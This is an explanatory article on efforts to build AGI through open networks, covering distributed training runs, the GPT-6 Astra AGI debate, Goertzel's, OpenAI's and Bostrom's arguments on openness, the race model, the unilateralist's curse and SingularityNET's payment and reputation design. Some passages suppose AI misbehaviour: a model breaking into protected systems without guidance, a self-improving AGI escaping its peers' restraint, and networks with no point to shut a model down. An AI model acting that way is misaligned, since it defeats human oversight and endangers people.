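# Decentralised efforts to build artificial general intelligence outside large developers

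## What decentralised AGI development means

Decentralised AGI development is the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) through open networks instead of inside one large company. AGI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, though people disagree about the definition and about whether AGI already exists. In an open network, many independent parties supply code, computing power, data or AI services under shared rules. The best-known example is SingularityNET, which began in 2017 as an online market where developers offer AI services in exchange for a crypto token, a tradable unit on a blockchain. Other projects train language models on computers that belong to many owners and communicate over the ordinary internet.

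These projects share an objection to the concentration of control over AI. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a position paper from the MIT Media Lab, Singh, Lu and colleagues argue that a few large organisations dominate AI because they hold the data and the computing power, so a small group of people decides how everyone else can use it. They add that hospitals and other holders of sensitive records hesitate to give them to a company that might misuse or leak them, and that people whose data went into the models have gone to court over consent and pay.

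"Decentralised" is an ambiguous term because a project can be open in one respect and as closed as any company in another. Identifying which aspects of a project are open takes some knowledge of how large models are made.

### How a large model is made

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a comparatively short program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a real document, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The model's knowledge builds up over a vast number of these small corrections, without anyone writing it in by hand.

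The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages of AI development. Developers first collect data and clean it by removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. In pre-training, the model repeatedly makes predictions and is corrected, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs). This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is poor at using it helpfully. Post-training shapes the model's behaviour through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards answers that people prefer or that a checker can confirm, such as a correct sum. Developers then build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters, release it, and keep monitoring and updating it.

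How a model is released makes the biggest difference to who controls it. A company can keep the weights on machines it controls and let customers send in questions, which also lets it cut those customers off. Or it can publish the weights, after which anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the company cannot take it back.

AGI development now happens in a few companies in large part because of the demands of pre-training. Assembling the data, staff and computing power for a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Electricity is also a constraint. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*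 (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, enough for around 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

Besides money and power, the way large training runs divide the work explains why the chips sit next to one another. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data, and after every step all the copies exchange their changes and average them. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a step takes 4 seconds of computing and the exchange takes 60 seconds over the public internet, so the chips do useful work only 6.25% of the time. Inside a data centre, special cabling can cut the exchange to a second or so. If the copies could instead work alone for 500 steps between exchanges, the chips would do useful work more than 97%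 of the time, even over the internet. But copies that train alone drift apart, and a naive version of this approach ruins the model. Training over the internet became practical only when researchers found ways to exchange changes rarely, or to send far less each time, without doing that damage.

A group with enough chips would still have to rediscover much of what the leading companies know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers are very open about their methods, but that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed and tested, especially those that companies use only internally.

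### What can be open and what can stay closed

Singh and colleagues separate three things a project might decentralise: data, computation and coordination. Older technologies each managed part of this. Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without moving patient records, but a central server usually runs the process. Volunteer computing uses the public's processors for scientific calculations, but it has weak ways of checking the work and gives contributors little reward. Open-source software spreads the writing of code among many people, but code is free to copy, and data, chips and networks are harder to share that way.

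For AGI projects, a finer division is more useful: code, computing power, data, weights, running the model, decisions and ownership. A project can decentralise some of these without the others. Open code without weights gives newcomers a way to train a model, but not a trained model. Open weights give the public a working model, but not necessarily the training data, without which outsiders cannot repeat the training or check what went in. Running the model also requires suitable hardware. Kryś and colleagues point out that one high-end Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. Serving such a model to the public at scale still takes clusters of specialised chips that most people cannot afford.

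Advertising for decentralised projects tends to leave out who makes the decisions. Someone chooses the training data, the settings, when to stop training and which requests the finished model will refuse. Ownership is a separate matter, since the people who earn money from a network or hold its crypto tokens are not necessarily the people who run its computers.

The Covenant-72B project was open in some ways and restricted in others. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. The training was permissionless, meaning that anyone who followed the protocol could take part without approval, and the project published the weights under an Apache licence, which lets others use, change and sell them. In those two respects it was about as open as a training run gets. But the project expected each participant to bring at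 least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are data-centre chips that people don't usually have at home. A validator, a participant that scores the others' work, chose whose contributions entered the model in each round. The organisers fixed the data and settings in advance, and changed the schedule when fewer participants turned up than it assumed. They also did the last round of tuning themselves, outside the network.

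The table compares that run with a large laboratory, a conventional open-weight release and SingularityNET. The open-weight example is LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on its own cluster and then released for download.

| Project | Computing power for training | Weights | Who can run the model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory (GPT-6 Astra) | One company's run, in Texas | Closed | OpenAI and its cloud partners, for customers | OpenAI |
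| Open-weight release (LLaMA-2-70B) | One company's cluster | Open | Anyone with the hardware | Meta until release, then each user |
| SingularityNET | Each service provider arranges its own | Each provider's choice | Mostly the provider of each service | Providers for their own services; a foundation and crypto token holders for the network |
| Internet training run (Covenant-72B) | Anyone with enough GPUs | Open | Anyone with the hardware | Organisers and validator until release, then each user |

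Somebody who only wants to download a model would find the second and fourth rows almost identical. Meta will give away a model that it trained in the ordinary way, so training one across strangers' computers needs a justification beyond free access. The best one in the literature is insurance against losing that access. Kryś and colleagues suggest that decentralised training would matter most if the companies that now publish weights stopped doing so. A network of contributors could in principle carry on without them.

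### Distributed and decentralised training

A company can spread a training run over many sites and still make every decision itself. People often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably for any run that uses more than one building, and Kryś and colleagues wrote their paper largely to stop this. They use "distributed" for training across physically distant pools of computing power that one central entity coordinates. "Decentralised" training uses pools provided by a community, with no central coordinating entity. They classify the possible arrangements in a grid, by the number of contributing parties and the number of sites.

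| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical; no example yet | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 |

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, in 2024 with contributors on several continents. Another possible arrangement, for which this section has no example, is a training run in which several owners put their chips into one shared building.

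Large companies and decentralised projects rely on the same technical advances to train models across multiple sites, but they do so for opposing reasons. A large company uses several sites because no single place can supply enough electricity, and if it succeeds it can keep growing, which strengthens its lead. A decentralised project wants to counterbalance that lead. OpenAI is responsible for GPT-4.5 however many data centres it used, so a government knows whom to contact, but a training run with no coordinator might have no such contact. That would make it hard to apply laws that assume a large data centre and an owner.

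The written definition is stricter than the grid because it rules out a central coordinator, while the grid counts only owners and places. INTELLECT-1, the grid's own example, admitted only approved participants, as Lidin and colleagues point out. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol had become fully decentralised by 2025. They write that a network can stay centralised in two ways, either because all the updates pass through one server or because an organisation assigns the work and manages the machines. Covenant-72B dropped the approved list but kept a validator and an organising team. It therefore seems better to use "decentralised training" for any run on many owners' computers linked by the ordinary internet, and to ask separately for each run how much a central group still controls.

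### Whether AGI has already arrived

AGI has no settled definition either. OpenAI's charter defines it as AI that works autonomously and outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and the company has elsewhere described it as AI that is generally smarter than humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard and scores AI from 0 to 100% on tests adapted from human psychology. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed comparing AI with people across ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition (Fortune, 2026).

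In September 2026 the question of what counts as AGI spread beyond specialists. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification that "AGI has arrived". Huang had a financial interest in OpenAI's success. Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

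A few days later, the AGI Society, which is linked to the field's long-running conference and journal, reviewed the evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper found that neither man had named a test or a threshold, and that no test is generally accepted. It compared Astra's results with tests proposed over decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Some of Astra's scores are extraordinary, but they are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra had not been tested on some of the proposed abilities.

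Most of the argument was about Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the goal of unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, called this meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that the test covers only one part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for all of it.

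If AGI is loosely defined as AI that can do most intellectual work, Brockman's and Walsh's views are both defensible, because the two disagree more about what "most" requires than about what Astra can do. Whether Astra is AGI makes less difference to open networks than one might expect. If it is, one company built it, and the remaining dispute is over who may hold, inspect and run such systems. If it is not, the networks are still trying to build AGI, and a far richer competitor has come closer than they have.

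### Control, safety and power

Three questions recur in arguments over open networks: who can decide what the system does, who does the safety work, and who gains power. The layers matter because each question depends on different layers.

Who decides what a system does depends on who holds its weights and who sets the rules for training it. Fried reported that OpenAI chose which organisations got Astra first and reserved its strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Each person who downloads an open-weight model makes such choices independently. In a decentralised network, the people who write the protocol and operate the validators also make decisions, and they may be harder to identify than a chief executive.

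Safety work needs somebody with the authority to delay or withdraw a model. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add testing after judging that the model might be able to break into well-protected systems without human guidance. A developer cannot withdraw weights once they are published, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. A true peer-to-peer network might leave no point at which anyone could shut a model down, a problem that Kryś and colleagues say the field has recognised but not solved. But Singh and colleagues argue that when many parties share responsibility, one compromised component is less likely to bring down the whole system.

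Kryś and colleagues think that cheap, collectively owned models could keep people and countries from losing economic and political power. They also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any training method that the networks develop. Open entry may also spread power less widely than it seems to. For example, the Covenant-72B run was open to anyone, but joining required eight B200 GPUs.

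## The early case for open AGI and the first objections, to 2017

The case for building AGI in the open began with the idea that many minds, human and artificial, might work as one over the internet. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later co-founded SingularityNET, came to this idea in the 1990s. He and others called such a network the Global Brain, and he wrote a book about it, *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2001). *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes the Global Brain as a self-organising system of people, computers, data stores and the links between them.

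Some believers in the Global Brain thought AGI engineering was secondary, since the network was already growing more intelligent by itself. Goertzel disagreed, because he expected software eventually to surpass any system in which humans played a large part. He thought the network mattered because it could shape an AGI early in its development. Goertzel (2002) also pointed out that when a program of that time did something immoral, some human was to blame for setting it up that way, and that this would change once AI could act by itself.

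In 2008 he co-founded OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that, Goertzel notes, grew from much older work and code. OpenCog was not a language model. It kept its knowledge in an explicit web of concepts and weighted links, and separate modules for reasoning, learning and attention all worked on that web. By 2012 the team was using it to control game characters and robots. Anyone could read and copy the code, but little else about the project was decentralised. The core ran as a single application, and the idea of having volunteers run pieces of it at home was still only an idea. (SingularityNET now develops its successor, Hyperon.)

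The Singularity Institute, a research group co-founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, helped start OpenCog. According to Goertzel and Pitt, the institute had come to prefer closed development by 2012.

### Nine proposals for a friendly open AGI

Goertzel and Pitt borrowed Yudkowsky's word "Friendly" for an advanced AI that acts with human benefit in mind. They doubted that anyone could guarantee Friendliness, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They made nine proposals:

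1. Design the AGI so that it can learn ethics in several ways, including by rule, by habit and by empathy.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction, at a pace that suits its stage of development.
3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it tightly to the Global Brain.
6. Bring people with opposing views into deep discussion, to build consensus.
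7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner, not later.

Several of these would work just as well in a secret laboratory, but linking the AGI to the Global Brain would not. Goertzel and Pitt imagined the AGI taking part in online games, where thousands of people could teach it ethics in parallel by reacting to its behaviour. They also wanted to use the internet to collect people's values and feed them into the system's top-level goals.

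That plan needs some agreement about values, which is why Goertzel and Pitt proposed the consensus-building. They thought the internet of 2012 was bad at building consensus because people online mostly talked to those who already agreed with them. They wanted a "blend" of values in which each side recognises enough of its own view to accept the whole, rather than an average of everyone's opinions. Their model was the scenario exercises that had helped opponents talk to each other at the end of apartheid. Yudkowsky had suggested having a program work out what humanity would want if it were wiser, but Goertzel and Pitt thought people should do that work themselves.

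The safety argument for a community of AGIs is that, if its members have similar ethics and similar power, the rest can restrain one that goes wrong. Goertzel and Pitt recognised that one member might improve itself too fast for the others to stop it. They hoped that a large network would make this difficult, and pointed to Bitcoin, which works as long as most of its participants behave as the design intends.

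They wanted to start developing AGI early so that it would progress more slowly. The same design would advance more slowly on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022, which would leave more time for ethics to keep up. They feared that otherwise someone less concerned with ethics would rush ahead by brute force. They were right about brute force, since the leading systems of 2026 came from enormous training runs, but an early start on OpenCog did not prevent this.

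They based the nine proposals on a more general distrust of "self-appointed elite groups". They argued that outsiders can find flaws in public code that insiders miss, and that secrecy is poor protection because somebody can corrupt the leaders of a closed group, seize its work by force or persuade a member to defect. They conceded that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something terrible. But they answered that terrorists had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks, since people with the skill to turn it into working technology rarely join terrorist groups. They admitted they did not know how far this protection extends. It seems weakest for AGI itself, because a finished AGI would supply the missing skill.

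### OpenAI's promise and its founders' doubts

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit.

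That project became OpenAI. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company and said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion. Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Altman, thought the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would be alone in having a superpower.

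Copies of the announcement differ slightly in their wording. In the text Conn posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), and in the quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), AI is to be distributed as broadly "as is possible safely". Other copies from that day omit "safely". Including the word gave OpenAI room to hold things back. In either version, OpenAI promised to share what it made but did not offer outsiders a say in what to make or when to release it.

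Doubts arose within weeks. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a blog essay called "Should AI Be Open?". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised its worry in an email of 2 January 2016, which Internal Tech Emails has published. If AI at some point improves itself very quickly (a "hard takeoff"), and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that as AI got closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed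 plans to become for profit business* (2024) reported that Musk agreed.

OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk. It wrote that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI", a reading that clearly helped its case. But the email dates from three weeks after the launch, when the research director was already planning for the openness to end. The public announcement had not mentioned such a plan.

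The need for money added to this pressure. OpenAI says that by early 2017 its leaders had realised AGI would take billions of dollars of computing power. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated the hardware would cost under $10 billion. The nonprofit's donations fell far short of that, totalling less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to Fortune. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company with a cap on investors' returns. In an October 2022 email to the board, quoted by Willison (2026), Altman proposed releasing a model that people could run at home, partly to discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new efforts to raise money.

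### Bostrom on openness now and later

OpenAI's launch started an argument among people who worried about AI risk, and Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found them divided. Many feared leaving AGI and its values to a few people. The fullest treatment of the issue came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He mostly uses "openness" to mean releasing code and promptly publishing algorithms and scientific ideas, and his verdict depends on how far ahead one looks.

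Bostrom favours almost any kind of openness in the short term. Software costs next to nothing to copy, so releasing it lets more people use what already exists. Over a somewhat longer period, requiring every developer to be open might discourage investment, because companies could no longer profit from ideas they had paid for. A single laboratory that chose to be open would not remove other developers' incentive to invest, and Bostrom thinks it would plausibly speed up research. He expects faster progress to do more good than harm over this period, despite worries about weapons, surveillance and jobs.

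For the long term, he asks how openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who hold such an AI to use it for the common good.

On control, his main concern is that openness brings competitors closer together. Suppose an AI is finished except for a safety mechanism that needs six more months of work. A developer with a two-year lead can wait and still be ahead. If everyone has the same algorithms, a developer who waits may lose the lead to a less careful rival, and the more rivals there are, the more likely one is to go ahead without the mechanism. The same problem arises if safety makes the AI slower. However, safety work may benefit more than other work from outside scrutiny, because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, which is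 tested all the time.

Bostrom also doubted that a community of AGIs would be safe. Having many AIs does not ensure that any of them will protect people. There were once many competing modern humans, and that did little to protect the other human species. Because laboratories would share code, open development might even make the AIs more alike, and they could all have the same flaw.

As Musk hoped, openness makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of AI for itself, but it also makes it harder for the world to act together. If a future technology, such as a cheap engineered microbe, heavily favoured attack over defence, someone in a world with many independent powers would probably use it.

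Sharing algorithms may not spread power very far. Once everyone has the same algorithms, who leads depends on computing power and data, and those who are already wealthy tend to have more computing power. Bostrom thought openness would help a small newcomer only if the last obstacle to AGI was a clever idea and not hardware. The size of the training runs in 2026 suggests that hardware matters a great deal, which is a disadvantage for an open network that shares its code but has fewer chips than its rivals.

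Bostrom leaned against openness about code and science in the final stages, at least for someone who gives future generations equal weight. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want speed, and so openness. He supported sharing safety techniques and generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. He also considered a policy of starting open and closing later, as Sutskever had proposed in private. This would capture the early benefits of openness and avoid the later dangers, but Bostrom saw that a developer who can close at any time has made no credible promise to share.

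### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report later published as a journal article in 2016, presents a mathematical model related to Bostrom's concern about close competition. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

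A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all the teams pick the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each such win is worth *se* more to it than a loss. But it also adds risk to the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. These effects cancel out at *s* = µ/*en*, so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/*en*, or zero once µ reaches *en*. More teams increase the danger because each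 is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by taking risks.

If teams know only their own capability *x*, they choose *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. If everyone's capability is public, the leader looks only at its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

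| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, having more teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, where the danger falls from 3% to 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. Knowledge of capabilities is never safer than complete ignorance. In the table, knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing only one's own when µ is 1, but more dangerous when µ is 5.

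"Information" here means knowing how capable the teams are. The model doesn't include shared code, so it can't show directly that open-source AI is dangerous. It connects to Bostrom's argument through the lead, Δ. If shared code narrows the gap between the top two teams, and both can see it, the leader takes fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects, because these reduce enmity or the number of teams. An open network could therefore lower the risk by drawing existing rivals into one project, or raise it by equipping many new ones to race. All of this assumes that the first team to finish takes a decisive prize and that safety precautions slow teams down. If either assumption is wrong, teams have much less reason to neglect safety.

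### The unilateralist's curse

Having more independent groups can be dangerous even if they all mean well and are not racing each other. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider an action that affects several parties and that any one of them can take alone. Each party acts if it estimates that the action would do good. Some estimates are too optimistic, and the action goes ahead even if only the most optimistic party favours it.

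Suppose 20 independent groups could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 64%. With five groups, it would be about 23%. In general, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* for *N* groups that each err with probability *p*.

The calculation is correct only if the errors are independent. If all 20 groups relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the figure would fall back towards 5%. Where any party can block an action, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council, the curse works in reverse and too little gets done.

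Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The groups can share their evidence before deciding, or each can demand a bigger expected benefit before it acts, knowing that it may be the most optimistic. They can also vote. If the 20 groups released the model only when a majority judged it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would be less than one in a billion, again assuming independent errors. This makes voting attractive for a network that makes decisions together, but the result must be binding. Where everyone has a copy of the weights, a group that loses the vote can release them anyway.

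Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not obviously support their advice, since much progress came from people who defied the majority. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses the concession to argue against their advice, because fear of punishment, loyalty and lack of funds already hold people back and a further rule of conformity would mainly slow progress.

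Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse matters most where no later check exists to catch the harm. Someone who finds a promising but possibly harmful malaria drug should usually pass it on, because it will still go through trials. Armstrong's example of a case without such a check is future AI, a new and under-regulated technology with a small chance of an extreme disaster. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model fits the case of no later check well, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

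An obvious solution is to let one party decide, which cuts the chance of a mistaken release in the worked case from 64% to 5%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest member of the group decides, and they admit that it offers no protection if that member is biased or mistaken. The 5% figure also depends on the controller being as careful and public-spirited as the average group, which commercial pressure or the desire for power could easily change. Nobody else could correct the controller's error. A lone controller could also make the opposite mistake and keep something valuable from everyone, whereas at least one of 20 independent groups would almost certainly release it.

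OpenAI's founders faced this problem in their own company. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that in 2017, during talks about a new structure, Greg Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they objected to an arrangement "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk replied that this was the final straw, and that they could either do something by themselves or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit.

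## SingularityNET from 2017: a market of AI services and a design for AGI

In 2017, Ben Goertzel started SingularityNET with the robot maker David Hanson and the blockchain specialist Simone Giacomelli. They wanted to create a market where anyone could sell AI services, and Goertzel also wanted a place to develop OpenCog, his design for AGI. That December, they raised about $36 million in roughly a minute by selling the market's crypto token.

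The founders' commercial argument was that many businesses need AI but lack the capital to develop it, while independent developers lack visibility and income, according to the abstract of a paper on the project, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The founders also had a political aim. In the second version of its white paper, SingularityNET (2019) wrote that the benefits of AI should not go only to "a small set of powerful institutions". The services then under development were more modest, and included programs to recognise faces, track gaze, detect laughter and separate the voices of several speakers.

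### Listing, calling and paying for a service

A developer who sells an AI service through SingularityNET runs it on a computer they choose, which can be a server rented from a large cloud company. The network only provides a way to find and pay for the service.

The developer installs a small program called a daemon alongside the service. SingularityNET describes it in developer documentation as an adapter for software that was not written for the network. The daemon checks who is calling, passes the request on in a form the service can handle, and collects the payment. The developer also adds the service to the registry, a public list on the Ethereum blockchain. SingularityNET explains alongside its published code that customers can search the registry by organisation, service name or tag.

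Recording every small payment on Ethereum would be slow, and the fee could exceed the price of the service. SingularityNET therefore uses an escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds customers' crypto tokens and releases them under fixed rules. A customer deposits tokens and sets some aside for one provider in a "payment channel" with an expiry date. With each request, the customer signs a message that lets the provider take the total owed so far from the channel. The daemon can check the signature without a new blockchain transaction. The provider can hand in the latest message when they choose and collect the total in one payment. If they never do, the customer can take the tokens back after the channel expires.

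Suppose a journalist wants an English summary of a recorded talk in Portuguese. With invented prices, the job would go like this:

1. The journalist searches the registry and picks a summarising service that charges 10 crypto tokens.
2. She deposits 50 in escrow and opens a channel of 20 for that service.
3. She sends the recording with a signed message worth 10. The service's daemon checks the message and passes the recording on.
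4. The summariser cannot handle speech or Portuguese, but it has channels of its own with two other services. It sends the recording to a transcription service with a message worth 4, then sends the transcript to a translation service with a message worth 3.
5. It summarises the English text and returns the result to the journalist.
6. Each provider collects from escrow. The summariser receives 10, has spent 7 and keeps 3.

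If she sends a second recording, her next message authorises a payment of 20, the total for both jobs, which the summariser can collect in one transaction. She never deals with the other two services.

The founders expected programs to do much of the buying. Giacomelli told The Innovator (2017) that AI agents would agree on the value of a job and pay each other automatically. According to the first white paper, quoted by Bitcoin Magazine, agents would be able to "exchange work and subcontract with a high degree of flexibility". SingularityNET's *Offer Network* (2018) sketches an alternative to money in which people and programs find chains of swaps that suit everyone involved, because a single price cannot express everything they value.

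Escrow protects the provider's payment much better than it protects the customer from bad work. The provider holds a valid signature before starting work, so the customer pays for the call even if the answer is useless. If the transcription service gets a name wrong, the error carries through the translation into the summary, and all three providers still get paid.

### Reputation and votes

The reputation system is meant to discourage bad work. A plain average of customers' ratings would be easy to manipulate, since anyone can open many accounts. SingularityNET's researchers worked on a system in which a rating counts for more if the rater has a good reputation and has paid more for the service.

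In a simplified version, the weight of a rating is the rater's reputation times the amount paid. Suppose an established customer with a reputation of 0.9 pays 10 crypto tokens and gives a service the top score of 1. Ten new accounts, each with a reputation of 0.1, pay 1 crypto token apiece and give it 0. The established customer's rating has a weight of 9 and the other ten have a combined weight of 1, so the service scores 0.9. A plain average would have given it about 0.09. The weights don't stop a provider from buying its own service through a second account and rating it highly, which costs the provider only the fees.

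The crypto token was also supposed to give its holders a say in running the network. The white paper called the network a "decentralized self-organizing cooperative", according to Built on Cardano, a directory of blockchain projects. Token holders would make most major decisions in the early phases, while the SingularityNET Foundation provided "high-level stewardship" and managed the network day to day. The hope was that the network would later become a true decentralised autonomous organisation, which its members govern through votes and code.

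In Deep Funding, SingularityNET's grants programme, the community votes on which outside projects receive money. Giving people votes in proportion to their crypto tokens favours the rich, since one person with a million tokens outvotes 999 people with a thousand each. A common remedy is to count the square root of each holding, so that 10,000 tokens give 100 votes. But the owner can then split them among 100 wallets of 100 each and get 1,000 votes. This is one reason identity matters in Deep Funding. Designers of a reputation system for the programme planned to link each person's wallets to a single pseudonymous identity.

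A service's owner can change it, raise its price or switch it off, and neither kind of vote gives outsiders control over it. Votes over the network matter more for questions such as which crypto token it uses. The token was first AGI and then AGIX, until SingularityNET joined the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance and adopted the alliance's shared token.

### Could trade between narrow services produce general intelligence?

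Goertzel told Verdict AI in 2017 that AI was advancing fast but was "highly narrow and modularised", with separate programs for playing Go, driving cars and looking for credit card fraud. He wanted to bring such programs together, and thought that a network of them might become much more general than any of its parts. CardanoCube's project description, *About SingularityNET*, gives the project "a central role in launching the technological singularity" by helping a self-improving AGI to emerge.

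The journalist's request shows what this would require. A programmer had decided in advance that a foreign talk needs transcription and then translation. A general intelligence has to make such plans itself, for requests nobody foresaw, so at least one service must already be good at breaking down unfamiliar problems. The services would also have to share what they learn in a form the others can use. Otherwise, when the transcription service gets better at Portuguese names, the translation service doesn't improve. Rewards would also have to go to the services that produced good work. A journalist who gets a bad summary gives the summariser a low rating, even if the transcription service caused the problem.

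The main objection is that payments alone do not make a market of services learn. Training adjusts each of a language model's weights according to how much it contributed to an error, but a payment carries far less information. The owner of the transcription service can see that somebody bought a transcript, but not which words were wrong. Ratings and prices can move customers from bad services to good ones, but they do not make any service more capable.

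A learning market is still possible. In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built a small artificial economy in which simple programs bid for the right to act, and each winner paid the previous one. Programs that lost money disappeared and new variants took their place. The economy learned to solve block-stacking puzzles, but it had one task with a clear score and could run through a vast number of transactions. SingularityNET's customers want different things and often can't tell whether an answer is right, and its services change only when their owners improve them. For general intelligence to emerge from such a market, much of the learning would have to happen inside the services, and the registry and escrow contract don't provide that learning. Goertzel's other project was an attempt to build a system that could.

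### Hyperon: shared memory and a language that can rewrite itself

OpenCog Hyperon keeps the older OpenCog's idea that several kinds of AI, each with its own strengths, should work on the same memory. In Hyperon, logic, neural networks and evolutionary search can all read and change what the others have stored.

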